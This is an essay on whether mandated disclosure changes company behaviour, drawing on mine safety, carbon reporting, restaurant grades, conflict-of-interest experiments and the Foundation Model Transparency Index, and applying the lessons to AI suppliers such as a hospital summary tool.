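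*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 owners covered by the rule with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, the covered mines had 11% fewer citations for safety violations and 13% fewer injuries after the rule took effect. The improvement came with a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

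The disaster itself might have frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. To check, the researchers looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. Both groups reacted to that law in the same way, so alarm after a disaster probably doesn't explain the result.

Republishing old information seems to have worked because it reached people who could put pressure on the owners. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers' description of SEC filings as "the billboards of the financial community". After a notice of imminent danger, the owner's share price fell 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds with a stated preference for socially responsible investments cut theirs most.

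Most system cards are more like the mine safety website. The supplier of the hospital's summary tool could draw more attention to its omission rate by putting it in the bid, which the buyer has to read anyway. Securities filings could likewise draw investors' attention to AI incidents, although they currently leave out nearly all of them. Government inspectors issued the mine citations, whereas AI developers mostly count their own failures.

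### Emissions in Britain and France

Since 2013, British listed companies have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Figures for individual factories and power plants were already in a public EU register, but a reader had to work out who owned each site and add up the numbers.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies from other European countries between 2009 and 2018. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly. The emissions data are unusually good because outside verifiers checked them in the same way before and after the carbon disclosure law.

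The register covers only direct emissions from European sites, so a company could have lowered its reported emissions by shutting its own power plant and buying electricity, or by moving production outside Europe. The same law introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the fall.

France has a broader law with much weaker results. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) examined 2,124 private companies that had to report between 2014 and 2021.

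| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Listed companies | All companies with more than 500 employees |
| Where they report | In the annual report | On the website of a little-known government agency |
| How they measure | By accepted methods, often with verified data | With a template but little guidance on method |
| Penalty for not reporting | Fines for directors who are reckless or do not take reasonable steps | None at first, €1,500 from the end of 2015, up to €10,000 from 2019 |
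| Result | Emissions about 8% lower than the comparison group's | 53% of the private companies filed at least one report |

Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file, so readers had the least information about the companies whose emissions mattered most. French companies also had to publish a plan for cutting emissions, but 75% of the plans for direct emissions contained no figures. Companies that gave figures went on to make larger cuts. This does not prove that giving figures helped, because Bourveau and colleagues could only follow companies that had filed at least twice, and these were probably the keenest to begin with.

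### Restaurant grades

Fung and his colleagues use the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows as their model case, but the grades now look less successful than they once did. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after grading began in 1998, inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 other places have since adopted grades, from New York City to South Korea.

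Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, challenged the finding about illness. They extended the original data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading started, and that illness was already falling by then. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

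In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion but accept that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, since a restaurant chain might clean up all its kitchens, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the grades may well have changed where people ate and how restaurants scored. But higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. *Fudging the Nudge*, which draws on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, reports problems in how cities designed and carried out grading.

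Where diners see a score also affects what they do. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp showed hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. When Yelp added a warning that appeared only for the worst restaurants, purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning also became less likely to get a second one.

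The Los Angeles dispute is a reason to measure the harm AI systems cause as well as their published scores. A supplier's test results could improve every year while the number of patients given a drug they are allergic to stays the same.

### What the successes have in common

In the mining and British emissions cases, the figure appeared in a document that people with influence over the company already read. Somebody else had counted or checked the underlying numbers, so the company could not easily make the figure look better than it was. Managers could also take steps to improve the result. Downar and colleagues found that companies with more sites, more industries and more foreign emissions made smaller cuts, perhaps because their managers found the cuts harder to organise.

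France lacked most of this. Its companies reported by different methods on a site with few readers, and those that ignored the law had little to fear.

AI disclosures today resemble the French reports more than the British ones. Developers choose their own tests and publish the results on their websites, and a buyer usually cannot compare two suppliers. Hospitals could make comparison easier by agreeing on one set of test notes, having their own pharmacists mark the summaries, and requiring every bid to include the result.

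### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) survey the research on whether disclosure requirements help people and conclude that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They found several hundred such requirements in the statutes of just three American states, covering subjects such as mortgages, surgery, pawnshops and dog breeders.

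Their main explanation is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and readers must notice, understand and use them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 33% of the time. Each new notice also competes with existing ones for the reader's attention. Worst of all, passing a disclosure law lets politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, so they may never adopt a rule that would solve it.

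Much of this applies to patients. A patient who receives a leaflet about the summary tool along with consent forms and a parking notice will probably not read it, and even if she did, she could do little about an omission rate of 0.2%.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is narrower than its title suggests. In The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*, they explain that it concerns information that one party to a transaction must give the other to help it decide. They do not object to companies reporting their emissions to a regulator that can act on them, and they think ratings and reviews by outsiders are useful. Their criticism therefore applies much more to the patient's leaflet than to a confidential filing with California or a set of independent test results.

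Ginger Jin replied in The Regulatory Review that disclosure can work even if customers ignore it. When the American health programme Medicare published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the centres with poor ratings, although patient numbers did not change. Some of that improvement may have been luck, because a centre that has an unusually bad year will often do better in the next one. Large water utilities that had to tell customers about contaminants reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, even though few customers could switch supplier.

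Eric Orts adds in *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, that having to report a figure can make a company examine itself. A supplier that has never counted missing allergies has to start counting before it can publish a rate, and may discover a problem by doing so.

The replies are convincing that disclosure changes what companies do, but not that the typical consumer notice works. In the examples with the best results, customers mostly did nothing, and managers acted because they expected investors, regulators or the press to react. A company with limited time should put more effort into the figures those groups will see than into another page for patients.

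### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure can also do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains from giving bad advice. In its experiment, as described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the volunteers were told this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. These volunteers ended up with less money than those who were not told.

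Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel free to mislead people because they have given fair warning.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to choose it, 52% did so when they did not know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Those told about the conflict trusted the adviser less, but felt that refusing would amount to an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private.

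The results change when advisers can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports an experiment in which advisers helped people estimate the number of dots in a grid and could choose to be paid for accuracy or for overestimates. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose to be paid for overestimates, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people whose estimates were within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14% to 35%.

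Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, remain doubtful about disclosure. They argue that experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Real bias is usually harder to see, and advisers may not notice their own.

These were games for small prizes, so they are weak evidence about how AI companies behave. They do suggest a risk when the auditor discloses that the supplier pays her. Readers may not know how much to discount her findings, and she may feel that disclosing the payment is enough. Disclosure is more useful if she can still turn down the fee, or choose to be paid by the hospitals instead. Similarly, a supplier that warns doctors to check every summary may feel less pressure to improve the tool.

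### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best record of how much AI companies disclose. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point and comes with a definition and an example of an acceptable answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tests for them, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers discuss the scores with the companies, which can clarify their answers.

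| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information that the researchers collected | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, and the researchers' own search for the other 6 | 41 |

The index's exact average score for 2025 is 40.69, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives as 40. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so nobody can yet use the index to tell whether the laws that took effect in 2026 have made a difference.

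The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in method. The researchers asked companies for reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is a small success for disclosure, since companies that knew they would be ranked released more information. But the 2023 score may have been low partly because nobody had asked companies for that information.

In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their addition accounts for roughly half of the fall in the average from 58.

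The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18, but Mistral had written its own report in 2024, and the researchers had to compile one for it in 2025. Some of the missing points may be for facts that Mistral would have supplied if it had taken part, though the public still knows less because it didn't.

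Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is easier to interpret, because the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Some companies clearly became less open, but the average fall is a poor measure of how much. When the indicators next change, the researchers could score a few companies on both the old and new sets, so that readers can separate the effect of the new indicators from changes in the companies' behaviour.

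The index also does not measure whether anyone uses the information. A company could score 95 with documents that no customer has opened.

### Why companies that sell to businesses score higher

The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. They averaged 78, according to Wan and colleagues, who also class Amazon as a business supplier. Amazon was in a middle group that averaged 36. The gap between the four business suppliers and the other nine companies is greatest for information about how they build their models, where the business suppliers earned about five times as many points on average.

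Bargaining power is a plausible explanation. A bank about to sign a large contract can ask where the training data came from and refuse to sign without an answer, while someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot can only accept the terms or leave. The bank also has lawyers and engineers who understand the answer, and it may have to explain its choice to its own regulator.

The evidence for this is thin, though, because there are only four such companies and one of them did not stand out. A bank can also get its answers in confidence, so its bargaining power does not explain why a supplier would publish them. Perhaps a supplier that has to answer the same question for 50 customers finds it cheaper to put the answer online. Smaller companies may also use openness to compete with rivals whose models are better known.

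If bargaining power matters, customers can gain more of it by acting together. A supplier may refuse one hospital that asks for an omission rate on children's notes, but would find it much harder to refuse forty that ask for the same rate and agree not to buy without it. The forty hospitals could also require the supplier to publish the rate for patients and smaller clinics.

### Companies' response to a public audit

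In an early AI example, companies responded quickly. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guessed people's gender from photographs, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first audit had not named.

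| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and all three had improved most for the group with the worst results. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates like those the named companies had started with. This suggests that being named made a difference, but it doesn't prove it, because there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they may have improved less on other pictures.

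The audit was much like the mine records. Outsiders produced a figure that anyone could understand and compare, the companies cared about their reputations, and engineers could fix the fault by retraining the software. A company has less reason to respond to an audit that names no companies.

### What an organisation can measure

Companies often count page views, which show only that somebody opened the document. It takes an afternoon to test whether readers understand it. The supplier of the summary tool could give its safety statement to hospital buyers and ask which wards should not rely on the tool yet. The right answer includes the children's ward, because the supplier did not test the tool on children's notes.

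The supplier can test two versions of a disclosure by giving each to a random half of the buyers. Suppose 30 of 50 buyers answer correctly with the old version and 40 of 50 with the new one. The new version is probably better, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points, so the supplier should not promise a particular gain. The supplier should test people who make these decisions rather than its own staff, who already know the answer.

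Understanding a disclosure is useful only if it can affect a decision. The supplier can ask buyers about their plans before and after they read the statement, then check a few months later what they did. It should count lost sales as well as changed settings, because the disclosure has also worked if a children's hospital reads it and decides not to buy.

The company can keep a list of the questions regulators ask about its filings. A question about a basic fact, such as which version the company tested, usually means the filing was incomplete. A question such as "Why did you set the threshold at 0.5%?" shows that somebody has read the filing and is thinking about it. If no questions arrive for a year, the filing may be clear or it may be unread, and the company can ask the regulator which.

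The hardest effect to measure is how many faults a company fixes because it published them, since it would have fixed some of them anyway. It needs a comparison, as the mine researchers did. A yearly record might read (the details are invented):

> In 2026 we published 14 faults in the summary tool before fixing them. We fixed 11 within 60 days, and an outside tester confirmed 9 of the repairs. We did not publish 16 other faults of similar seriousness, and we fixed 5 of those within 60 days. Four hospitals stopped using the tool on some wards after reading about a fault. Pharmacists at our customers' hospitals found missing allergies in 0.2% of summaries in January and 0.1% in December.

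The last sentence matters most to patients, although the tool might have improved without disclosure. The comparison between 11 of 14 and 5 of 16 is better evidence that publishing helped, unless the supplier chose to publish the faults that were easiest to fix. The supplier can rule this out by choosing at random which faults to publish, before its engineers estimate how long each repair will take, as long as it still tells every affected hospital about any fault that could hurt a patient.
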